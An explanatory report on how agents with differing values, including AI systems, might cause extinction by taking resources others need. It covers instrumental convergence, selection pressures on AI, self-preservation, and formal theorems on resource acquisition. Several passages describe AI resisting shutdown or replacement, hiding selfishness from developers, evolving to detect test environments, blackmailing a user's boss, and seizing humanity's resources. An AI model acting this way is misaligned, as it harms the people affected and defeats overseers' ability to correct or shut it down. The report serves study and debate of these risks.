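# Existential risk from competition over resources between agents with differing values

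## The argument and its terms

Existential risk from competition over resources is the risk that one agent wipes out others, or permanently ruins their prospects, by taking something they need to live. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a state, a company or an AI system. An agent can cause this harm without hating anyone. When a construction company clears a field for a new building, the excavator destroys any ant hills in the way. The company has nothing against ants, but the foundations and the nest cannot occupy the same ground. Even if an engineer noticed the ants, the plans would not change, because the ants' deaths would matter so little compared with the cost of moving the building.

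Several philosophers and AI researchers have asked what would happen if humans were in the position of the ants. Their reasoning, put in a form that does not depend on who the agents are, is the argument from self-preference. It has five steps:

1. An agent gives the survival of others little weight compared with its own survival or goals.
2. The agent and the others need the same rival resource, meaning something, such as land, energy or matter, that one agent's use leaves less of for everyone else.
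3. More of the resource helps the agent.
4. The agent can take the resource at a cost it is willing to bear.
5. No deal with the others would serve the agent better than taking.

If all of this is true, the agent takes the resource and the others lose what they live on.

In ordinary life, these conditions seldom all hold at once. Most people would save their own life before a stranger's, yet they buy bread from the baker instead of robbing him. This is partly because they care about him, but even a customer who didn't would pay, because robbery risks prison and a loaf is cheap. The ants have none of these protections. They cannot meaningfully resist an excavator, and they have nothing the company would buy.

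An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of what a species or civilisation could have become. Torres (2016) uses a similar definition in *Agential Risks*, a survey of the kinds of agent that might cause such a catastrophe, and points out that it refers only to consequences. An agent that kills everyone as a side effect of building something therefore counts the same as one that poisons everyone on purpose. For competition over resources to pose an existential risk, one agent has to take so much of a resource that the losers have no reserve and no substitute. Humans would be in that position if they lost all farmland, but an ant species that lost one field would not.

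### Malice, indifference and self-preference

Malice is wanting others to come to harm. Indifference is giving no weight to what happens to them. Self-preference is giving one's own survival more weight than theirs, without wishing them harm. Suppose a passenger on a sinking ship takes the last seat in a lifeboat, leaving someone else in the water. If she then throws him a rope because she loses nothing by it, she has shown only self-preference. An indifferent passenger would not bother with the rope, and a malicious one would try to drown him.

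When there is no easy way to help someone, an agent that puts itself first and one that is indifferent to others behave identically, and the difference may not matter to the person who needs help. Motives still matter for prediction, though. A malicious agent seeks out victims, whereas an indifferent agent leaves alone anyone who has nothing it needs and does not obstruct it, and it will accept a bargain that benefits it.

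The argument also changes which agents seem likely to cause human extinction. Torres argues that a person who set out to cause it would have to be both suicidal and "omnicidal", meaning that they wanted every other human dead. Few candidates meet both conditions, because states and political terrorists tend to value their own survival. An agent that could survive without humans would not need to be suicidal. The desire to survive makes a state unlikely to destroy humanity on purpose, but it would give such an agent a motive to take what humans need.

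Torres therefore holds that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, need not be malevolent to pose an existential risk, and that it would more probably destroy humanity because people happened to be in the way of its goal. Torres nonetheless discusses this case under "terror", meaning deliberate catastrophe, rather than "error", meaning accidental catastrophe. Neither label fits well, because the builder clears the ground deliberately and could easily find out that this kills the ants, but does not do it in order to kill them.

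### Final, instrumental and misaligned goals

An agent can also try to survive without valuing survival for its own sake. A final goal is what an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, describes a robot whose only final goal is to play chess. If somebody turns it off, it can't play any more games, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard. A sufficiently capable robot would therefore act to prevent being turned off, even though nobody gave it a wish to live.

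In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the general pattern instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals because certain things are useful for almost any purpose. These include survival and resources. He notes that humans often seem to value survival for its own sake, while an artificial agent might place no final value on it and still protect itself, because goals that extend into the future are usually more likely to be achieved if the agent is around to work on them. The first step of the argument from self-preference therefore does not require anything like a survival instinct, and an agent that values only its chess games and gives no weight to anyone else's life satisfies it.

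Misaligned goals are goals of an AI system that its developers did not intend or that are undesirable from a human point of view. The better-known argument from misaligned goals holds that an advanced AI with the wrong goals, whatever they are, would seek resources and power at humanity's expense. It overlaps a good deal with the argument from competition, because a misaligned AI that gives humans no weight and wants their land or energy fits both. But all five steps above can also hold between two human states or two species, with no AI involved. And some misaligned systems would kill without competing for anything. Torres gives the example of a superintelligence that exterminates humans in order to eliminate human sadness.

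### When taking pays better than trading

The argument is easier to test with quantities in it. Let G be what the resource is worth to the agent, C the cost of taking it, L the loss to the others, w the weight the agent gives that loss, and T what the agent would gain by trading instead. The agent does better by taking than by trading or by leaving the resource alone when

G − C − wL > T and G − C − wL > 0.

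This is the taking condition, an illustration made up for this report only to show which quantities the argument depends on. It is not a result from the literature. An agent with a weight of 1 would count the others' losses exactly as it counts its own. The cost C includes all the downsides of taking for the agent, such as effort, the chance of defeat and later retaliation.

Suppose G is 10, C is 2, L is 100, w is 0.01 and T is 3. Taking the resources is then worth 10 − 2 − (0.01 × 100) = 7 to the agent. A deal is worth only 3, so the agent takes them. It ends up 4 better off than with a deal, while the others lose 100. The table shows how the choice changes with these values.

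| Change from the starting case | Value of taking | Value of trading | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | Takes |
| w rises to 0.06 | 2 | 3 | Trades |
| C rises to 7 | 2 | 3 | Trades |
| T rises to 8 | 7 | 8 | Trades |
| w rises to 0.09 and T falls to 0 | −1 | 0 | Leaves the resource alone |

With the other numbers at their starting values, the agent trades instead of taking once w, the weight it gives other people's losses relative to its own, passes 0.05. It can therefore be far from impartial and still trade. If no trade is available, the weight has to reach 0.08 before the agent holds back. Both thresholds depend on the others losing ten times what the agent stands to gain. If the resource were worth 100 to the agent and everything else stayed the same, taking would still be worth 93 at a weight of 0.05.

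Lowering w from 0.01 to zero, which is full indifference, raises the value of taking the resource only from 7 to 8. So the argument applies to agents that care too little about others, even if they care somewhat, and how little is too little depends on the stakes. Malice corresponds to a negative w. If w is −0.01, an agent with no use for the resource (G = 0) would still give up 0.5 to take it, which an indifferent agent would not do, because the malicious agent counts the others' loss of 100 as a gain of 1.

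The condition simplifies the choice to a single decision, with known numbers, to take everything or nothing. Real agents have to estimate C, sometimes badly, and a trade valued at 8 yields that much only if the other side keeps its word.

### From Hobbes to artificial agents

The reasoning is much older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described how people would live with no government over them. If two men "desire the same thing, which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy", he wrote in chapter 13, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other to reach an end that is "principally their own conservation". His example involves both a rival resource and self-preference. He named competition, distrust and the desire for reputation as three causes of quarrel. He did not think the men wicked, and wrote that their desires are "in themselves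 no sin". In chapter 14 he concluded that in such a condition every man has a right to everything, "even to one another's body".

Hobbes, however, assumes that men are roughly equal, and his account depends on this. The weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who are in the same danger, so nobody can attack in complete safety. In the terms above, C is never negligible for long. Because all of them are vulnerable, fear of death also inclines them to peace, and they can work out by reason that each should give up his right to everything, provided that the others do the same. A being that had nothing to fear from the others, and nothing to gain from their cooperation, would have no such reason to agree.

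*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that AI systems with harmless goals may still cause harm. Omohundro uses "drives" for the tendencies he expects in advanced systems, meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One of these drives is to acquire resources. In his lecture based on the paper, he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that a system would have no particular prior concern about whom it hurt in getting them. In other words, w, the weight a system gives to others' welfare, is zero unless somebody raises it. His later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) returns to the chess robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. If others hold the resources, Omohundro lists trade, theft and murder among the ways to get them.

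The best-known sentence on the subject comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for people, but that their bodies are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky was supposing an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, which could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Such an AI would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. Both C and T are then close to zero, and only w can protect anyone. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion, writing that the rearrangement is fatal unless the AI chooses it with regard to its effect on living things and people.

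The remark about atoms rests on a strong assumption about technology as well as one about motives. Torres quotes it without the nanotechnology, but adds that a superintelligence becomes a threat only when it is coupled with destructive tools, which it might find ready-made or build. An indifferent AI that still depended on human power stations and repair crews would have much more reason to keep people alive.

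Bostrom came closest to stating the taking condition in words. His example is a superintelligence whose one final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Its makers might arrange for cooperation with humans to be its best way of getting more decimals, and it cooperates as long as that remains true. If it ever expects more decimals from destroying the human species than from continuing to cooperate, its behaviour changes at once, even though its goal stays the same. Years of good conduct would therefore be weak evidence about what such an agent would do with more power. In a footnote, Bostrom remarks that human beings might be threats to it and "certainly constitute physical resources".

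Popular versions of Bostrom's argument tend to omit its conditions. Agents that cannot easily acquire resources, or turn them into something useful, may often find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. The same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power, though Bostrom conceded that the strategic considerations in that case are not yet well understood. Instrumental convergence itself is disputed. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine it for agents whose desires are picked at random, and finds that rationality makes them more likely to choose in certain ways, such as leaving less to chance and preserving their present desires. This supports part of Bostrom's list, but a tendency to leave less to chance is not enough to give an agent reason to take the resources other people live on.

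## Why an agent would put its own survival first

The argument from self-preference assumes an agent that puts itself well ahead of others. Most readers will accept that some people are like this, but the assumption needs more defence for a machine, which could have been built differently. There are three main explanations of why such an agent might protect itself. Selection can make self-protecting agents common, an agent can protect itself because it has a goal to finish, and a model that learns from human writing can pick up human attitudes to death.

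Self-preference combines a desire to survive with a low w, the weight the agent gives to what others lose. A mother may strongly want to stay alive for her children and still be ready to die for them. Explaining why an agent protects itself therefore does not necessarily explain what it would do to anyone else.

### Selection

Natural selection needs surprisingly little to get going. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote and discuss:

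1. Individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

Computer programs can meet these conditions as well as animals can, because none of the conditions requires DNA. Suppose one program in a thousand initially makes a backup of itself before every risky update, and that such programs leave 10% more copies per round than the others. Even if they have no information that anyone could delete them, they are in the majority after 73 rounds and make up about 93% of the population after 100.

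The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied this reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He holds that AI development meets all three conditions, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever does well. He then argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. He also argues that competition between companies and between armies may let selection shape AI more than its designers' intentions do. One of his examples compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one that a firm has built into its daily operations. Because the second is harder to remove, it is more likely to be running next year and to serve as the model for its successors.

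One objection is that selection has also produced much cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. Biologists explain such behaviour partly by kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping a brother spreads when he gains more than twice what the helper loses. Reciprocity can sustain cooperation between strangers if they meet again or hear about each other's conduct. Groups of cooperators can also outcompete groups whose members cheat one another.

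Hendrycks considers all of these and expects none to protect people. AI systems would be far more closely related to each other than to humans, so kinship would make them favour their own kind. Living in groups might do the same, as with chimpanzees, which help their own troop and viciously attack others. Reciprocity raises T, the gain from trading, without changing w, and its protection ends when humans have nothing left that the AIs want. Hendrycks's replies are convincing for AIs that far surpass people at everything, but much less so for systems that still need people to run their power supply.

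Boudry and Friederich have a better objection. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differential reproduction, but point out that the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too. Breeders selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack humans, or at least stop them from breeding. The result is the opposite of the selfishness Hendrycks predicts. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial to whether AIs turn out selfish.

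The usual test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still domesticated by that test, because people decide which to develop and release. They accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since some breeders have deliberately produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could select AIs for killing efficiently. They also argue that if AI systems designed their own successors, selection would still not be blind, since the designers would have foresight. That is true, but the designers' foresight would not by itself protect people. Human breeders select for docility towards humans because aggressive animals can hurt them, and an AI choosing its successors might have no such reason.

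A selfish AI might work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. But an experiment with far simpler programs suggests that hiding can evolve without a motive. Rainey (2023) recounts how Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in digital organisms, tried to control which mutants survived by examining them in a separate test environment. Mutants evolved that could sense when they were outside the main environment. Ofria randomly varied the test so that they could no longer tell, and mutants then evolved that hedged their bets. Rainey stresses that these organisms differ greatly from current AI systems. They were also copying themselves by the thousand, the condition that Boudry and Friederich say AI does not yet meet.

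So a lot depends on who controls the copying. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat, but thinks they overstate how near it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and his colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

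It isn't obvious how people would notice that they were losing control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to use in governance, and ask for a reproducible way to tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls. House cats illustrate the difficulty, since they live with people but most of them choose their own mates.

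### Survival as a means to a goal

An agent may protect itself even if no process of selection shaped it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), says "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Omohundro's chess robot illustrated the same point, but coffee is the more useful example because fetching it is a task that ends.

Such a robot values its survival only to the extent that surviving makes success more likely. Let p be the chance that the coffee arrives if the robot survives, q the chance that it arrives if the robot is destroyed, and V the value the robot places on the coffee. Its survival is then worth (p − q) × V. The table uses invented numbers, with V set at one cup.

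| Situation | p | q | Value of survival, in cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can fetch the coffee | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A second robot is standing by | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The coffee is on the table | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot's battery is about to set fire to the kitchen, and a second robot is standing by | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 |

The robot has no objection to being destroyed once the coffee has arrived, and if its battery endangers the kitchen, it should prefer to be destroyed. Unlike most people, it has no attachment to itself in particular, so any machine that will fetch the coffee equally well is an adequate replacement. It should therefore object much more to a change in its goal, which would leave nobody working on the coffee, than to being deleted while a copy carries on.

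Goals without an end point are more worrying. Bostrom's pi calculator always has another decimal to find, so its survival stays valuable as long as no equally good successor exists. Even a coffee robot might keep running after delivering a cup if it were only 99.9% sure that the cup had arrived and wanted to check. Survival would then be worth at most a thousandth of a cup to the robot, but if w is zero, the only thing that weighs against even that small value is whatever the robot would lose by resisting.

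Instrumental reasoning doesn't make w low. Suppose a robot nurse's only goal is to keep a patient alive. It has as much reason as the coffee robot to avoid destruction, but it would accept destruction if that saved the patient. Instrumental reasoning explains why both robots protect themselves, but only their final goals explain why the coffee robot would let a person die to get the coffee.

The argument also assumes that the agent has a goal that lies in the future, understands that someone could stop it, and chooses its actions by their effect on the goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) therefore says that not every AI system will protect itself. A chess program tries to win, in a sense, but Boudry and Friederich point out that it has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, so it can't resist being unplugged. They add that developers have strong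 incentives to build systems that do understand their own situation, because such systems will be much more powerful.

Some critics think the word "goal" is misleading. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, contrasts the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self, with the narrow, context-dependent targets of software. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* similarly argues that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control and need not develop ambitions to survive. A goal such as "fetch the coffee unless someone tells you to stop" would remove the motive to resist, if the system actually had that goal. But this argument depends largely on the system being properly designed, and in Russell's example the designer leaves the condition out. Even a narrow target that applies only this afternoon gives the robot a reason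 to keep running until the evening.

### Attitudes learned from human text

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns by predicting the next words in an enormous body of text. People wrote most of that text, and most people don't want to die. They have also written many stories about machines that feel the same way. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, learns that the crew mean to disconnect it and kills all but one of them. A model that has learned how such scenes go may continue one by having the computer resist. This is only fiction if the model is writing dialogue, but if its output operates an email account or a server, the model can take real actions to resist being shut down, without necessarily feeling fear.

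Models have tried to avoid replacement in experiments. Futurism's *Drive to Survive* attributes this apparent self-preservation to patterns in training data and poor instruction-following, and warns against equating it with a biological drive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says imitation is one way AI agents may acquire misaligned goals, but it expects self-preservation to emerge mainly because it is useful. It also mentions that people might deliberately install the goal, either because they would be glad to see AI replace humanity or because they want to talk to something more human.

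Imitation has different implications for w than selection and instrumental reasoning do. Human writing contains soldiers who throw themselves on grenades and old people who accept dying, as well as HAL. It also contains much concern for others, and a model that learns the fear of death from people may learn their scruples too. The outcome may therefore depend heavily on which human pattern a situation calls up. A model's response to a prompt that reads like the start of a thriller is poor evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use, though it may be good evidence of what it can do. The imitation explanation also assumes that what the model learned about death persists through later training, in which developers reward some responses and discourage others.

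### The case against a survival drive

The best-known argument that machines would not have a survival drive is *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because the two went together in the history of violent primates. In their view, intelligence helps an agent pursue goals but does not supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, but AI systems did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. To show that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, LeCun and Zador add that orangutans are highly intelligent but live largely solitary lives, and that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

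This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence alone produces ambition, but it doesn't apply to Russell's example, in which the robot has no survival instinct and has exactly the goal someone gave it. The argument also predates the spread of chatbots built on language models, which learn from text written by a species shaped by natural selection, even though they never went through it themselves.

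*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) develops the evolutionary objection much further. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, starts from the fact that a living body must constantly rebuild itself. It takes in food, repairs its parts and gets rid of waste, and it dies if this process stops. Evolution has given it many mechanisms for staying alive, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, whereas a river that runs dry does nothing about it. In Heylighen's view, a language model is like the river. If the electricity failed, it would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. Users provide its goals, and developers and customers select it for usefulness, which makes it more likely to flatter people than to compete with them.

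Heylighen also disputes the idea of an agent ruled by one overriding goal, on which many stories of AI catastrophe depend. Animals and people have many partly inconsistent values that hold each other in check, rather than a single quantity to maximise, and he thinks this makes them adaptable. Language models absorb a similar mixture from human writing. If a user asked a language model for a system to maximise paperclip production, Heylighen argues, the model would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it learned would make that a plausible next step.

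Heylighen says that an agent that judged every step by its effect on one goal would be unable to think. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game has some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has far more possibilities than chess. An AI that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, tree roots and sunspots, and then how its remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites increases the risk of rust. He concludes that no such agent could achieve the sweeping instrumental goals that the catastrophe stories require.

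The calculation does not fully support Heylighen's conclusion. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, because they use approximations and look at promising moves first. Heylighen also describes how rules of thumb make hard problems manageable. "Stay in working order" looks like an excellent rule of thumb, since it helps with many tasks and saves an agent from working out the benefit each time. An agent that could never list all possible obstacles might still notice that a technician is about to switch it off.

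Heylighen's point about mixed values is stronger. An agent with many human values is less likely to have a w near zero, and more likely to drop a plan that serves one value but harms the others. But people have such values too, and Heylighen's account of them includes wars and coups. He attributes these to evolved drives that AI lacks. Yet he accepts that an AI trying to help a user who is about to be sacked might look for material to blackmail the boss, and he relies on training to prevent this. That AI would be doing harm to achieve someone else's goal, without any survival drive. The same reasoning could lead it to decide that staying switched on would help the user.

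### How far self-preference is permissible

An agent that puts itself first may be doing nothing wrong. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes based the right to everything on what he called the right of nature, each man's liberty to use his own power, as he sees fit, to preserve his own life. Such a liberty places no duty on anyone else, so two castaways can both have a right to the only flask of water, and neither wrongs the other by reaching for it.

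Even Hobbes limited the right to put one's own survival first. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he wrote that everyone can be expected to do all he can to get what he needs to stay alive, and that anyone who stands in the way for the sake of things he could do without is to blame for the war that follows. The right therefore covers a castaway who needs water to survive, but not one who already has a full barrel and wants a reserve.

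The lifeboat case from the first section suggests another limit. Few people would condemn the passenger for taking the last free seat or refusing to give it up afterwards, but most would condemn her for throwing out somebody already seated, although in each case one person lives and another drowns. An English court took a similar view in 1884, when it convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murdering a dying cabin boy, whom they had then eaten. It rejected the defence that they would otherwise have starved. Taking farmland from people who live on it resembles throwing someone out of the boat, while taking energy or matter that nobody yet uses is closer to taking an empty seat, at least until somebody else needs it.

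Samuel Scheffler proposed in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that a person may give her own interests more weight than other people's, up to some limit. If the limit is a factor of M, w may be as low as 1/M. Shelly Kagan objected that such a rule would let people harm others for their own benefit as well as decline to help them. The lifeboat case supports Kagan, since the passenger has the same amount at stake whether she sits down first or throws somebody out.

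It is also unclear whether a machine could claim the permission. People excuse the passenger because she would lose her life. A coffee robot would lose only the chance to deliver a drink, and if Heylighen is right that present AI systems feel nothing, its destruction would be no loss to it. An AI whose survival mattered to it would have a better claim, but the limits on harming others would still apply.

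Agents who each act on a permissible preference can still cause many deaths. Suppose a well yields 100 litres a day and 50 households each need two litres a day to survive. If each takes two, everyone lives. If each tries to take three in case tomorrow is worse, 33 households get their three litres and the other 17 don't get enough. The extra litre is a modest precaution, and no household has attacked another or wished it harm. A family that doesn't know what tomorrow will bring could reasonably think it needs the third litre, though Hobbes might call it superfluous.

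A limit like Scheffler's doesn't solve this, because it applies to one choice at a time. Suppose M is 1,000, and count only lives. One agent is not allowed to save itself by taking what keeps 2,000 people alive, but 2,000 agents are each allowed to save themselves by taking what keeps one person alive, and the same 2,000 people die. If the deaths are spread across groups, a society may recover. But if all the survivors belong to one group and all the dead to another, the second group can disappear without any agent exceeding its limit. Preventing that would take a limit on the total that all the agents draw from the resource, like a fishing quota set for a whole fleet.

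## Why an indifferent agent would take what others live on

The households at the well could use only so much water. A third litre was a sensible precaution, but nobody would have fought for a thirtieth. Omohundro and Bostrom both think that an artificial agent might have no such limit, because almost any goal could make use of more energy and matter. If such an agent also gave no weight to the people who live on that energy and matter, it would have a reason to take these resources and no reason of its own to stop. Two other researchers later turned their argument into a mathematical model, which makes it easier to see what the conclusion depends on.

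### Why almost any goal calls for resources

In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, Omohundro concludes that his chess robot would have reasons to break into other people's computers and rob banks. It would also have a reason to hurry, because a resource acquired early is useful for longer and the first agent to acquire it can keep others out.

Omohundro also argues that a system does best when one more unit of a resource would help its goal equally wherever the system put it, which he calls the resource balance principle. If a unit used for sensors would do more good in memory, the system should move it. He applies the principle to the parts of a single system, but an indifferent agent could apply it to the rest of the world too. A joule of energy in a wheat field does nothing for a chess robot's goal but would help a little in its processor, so the robot gains by moving it.

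People pile up wealth largely for social reasons, such as status and influence. Bostrom thinks an AI without those reasons could still want far more than the computing power needed to run its own mind, because the value of resources depends on what their owner can make of them. With advanced technology, an AI could turn matter and energy into faster thinking, backup copies or defences against attack, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

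He also expects resources to become easier to acquire. His example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. An agent that could make one would need only a single launch and might eventually get a large part of the observable universe. When acquiring resources takes so little effort, even small gains are worth having. An AI that cared only about its home planet would still have a reason to harvest other stars, because it could use the material and energy to strengthen the planet's defences and to build computers that plan how best to use the planet.

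An agent whose goal has a definite end may still keep taking resources to check its work, as the coffee robot might. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips and uses ever more resources to make sure it has them. Each check is worth less to the AI than the one before, but any gain is enough if using resources has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do. The example depends on there being no downside at all, because if each check were even as bad for the AI as losing a billionth of a paperclip, it would stop when the next check was worth less than that.

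In the taking condition, Bostrom's arguments imply that G, the value of the resource, stays above zero and that C, what the agent gives up to take it, falls towards zero. They don't change w, the weight the agent gives to what others lose.

### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put this reasoning into a mathematical model. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. They admit that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

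It might be possible to predict that a very capable agent will end up with the resources without knowing how it will get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to chess, where a weak player can't predict the moves of a strong program but can predict with great confidence that he will lose. They make the comparison in response to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do.

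The model universe consists of separate regions. Each region's next state depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there. For example, a universe might have two regions, a workshop and a wood where owls live. The workshop's state includes how many chairs are in it, and the wood's state includes which trees are standing.

The agent has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. These include energy, matter, machines and techniques. Resources make actions possible. For example, the agent needs a saw to fell a tree. An action may use up resources or produce new ones.

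How well things have gone by the agent's own standard is its utility. In this model, utility is a sum over the regions:

U = U<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) + U<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>2</sub>) + … + U<sub>n</sub>(s<sub>n</sub>),

where s<sub>i</sub> is the state of region i when the agent has finished. The agent considers every plan that its resources allow and chooses one with the highest U.

An agent is indifferent to region i if U<sub>i</sub> is the same whatever state the region is in. A chair maker who doesn't care about trees or owls is indifferent to the forest in this sense, and goes there only for things to use in the workshop. The owls are part of the forest's state, as people would be if they lived there.

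The last ingredient is what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan for one region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something new. Taking a saw into the woods and bringing it back with some timber is a cheap lunch for the chair maker. Gathering fallen branches by hand is a free lunch, because it needs no equipment. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only what those plans leave spare, so the chair maker must not need the saw in the workshop while it is in the woods.

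Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain the idea with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, requiring every step to return what went in. A panel may take a year or more to return the energy used to make it, so solar panels qualify only if one step in the model is long enough to cover both making the panel and recovering the energy.

### The three theorems

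Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i. Let b be an optimal plan, and let c be a cheap lunch in region i that is compatible with it. Then there is an optimal plan that takes new resources from region i. If b takes nothing there, the agent can follow c in region i and b everywhere else, and

U(b with c) = U(b).

The agent loses nothing by the change, because c doesn't interfere with the other regions and the agent doesn't care what happens in region i. But it may gain nothing either. If the chair maker already has all the timber he can use, felling more trees and leaving them standing are equally good for him.

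Theorem 2 deals with resources that are useful. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from region i. Let B be what it can get from them with the help of resources that a compatible cheap lunch in region i provides. If the agent is indifferent to region i and

B > u,

then every optimal plan takes new resources from region i.

Suppose the chair maker has enough timber of his own for five chairs, and could make eight with timber from the wood. Then u is 5 and B is 8. Let k be the value he places on the wood, which stays the same whatever happens to it. A plan that includes felling trees is worth 8 + k. A plan that takes nothing from the wood leaves him with only his own timber, so it is worth at most 5 + k. Since 8 + k is greater than 5 + k for any k, the best plan must take something from the wood. The cheap lunch guarantees that the new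 timber adds to what he already had.

In Theorem 3 the agent may care somewhat about region i. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst possible states of that region. Every optimal plan still takes new resources from it if

B > u + Δ.

The proof compares the worst case for taking with the best case for not taking. If the chair maker fells trees, he gets at least 8 plus the lowest value the wood could have. If he takes nothing, he gets at most 5 plus the highest value it could have. So he will certainly take something if the difference between the highest and lowest values, Δ, is less than three chairs. Indifference is the case where Δ is zero.

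Theorem 3 resembles the taking condition when no trade is on offer. B − u is the agent's gain from the resource, and Δ is the most its concern for the region could count against taking it. But because the theorem allows for the worst possible damage, an agent may take resources even when the inequality fails. Someone who values a wood as much as 100 chairs might still gather fallen branches there, since this does the wood little harm.

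### A universe of eight bits

To illustrate the theorems, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1, or the reverse. The agent wants 1s, and it gives each region a weight that sets the value of each 1 in that region.

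In a version with two regions, region g has four bits, all 0, and a weight of 1. Region h, where people live, has four bits and a weight of 0. The agent starts with no energy. If it spares h, it has to burn two of the bits in g to flip the other two, which gives it a utility of 2. If it burns all four bits in h, it can flip all four in g and get 4. So u is 2 and B is 4, and by Theorem 2 every optimal plan takes something from h. Here, the only way to reach 4 is to burn all of h.

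Now suppose that the bits in h are all 1s and the agent gives each a weight of v. The region is worth 4v if the agent leaves it alone and nothing if the agent burns it all, so Δ is 4v. Theorem 3 therefore guarantees that the agent will interfere if 4 > 2 + 4v, that is, if v is below 0.5. The table shows the agent's utility from three plans.

| Plan | 1s left in g | 1s left in h | Utility if v = 0 | Utility if v = 0.25 | Utility if v = 0.75 |
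|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare h | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Burn two bits in h | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Burn all of h | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In this example, an agent that values a bit in h, the region where people live, a quarter as much as a bit in g, its own region, still destroys all of h. If it values a bit in h three quarters as much, it leaves h alone, so the people are safe even though the agent values their region less than its own.

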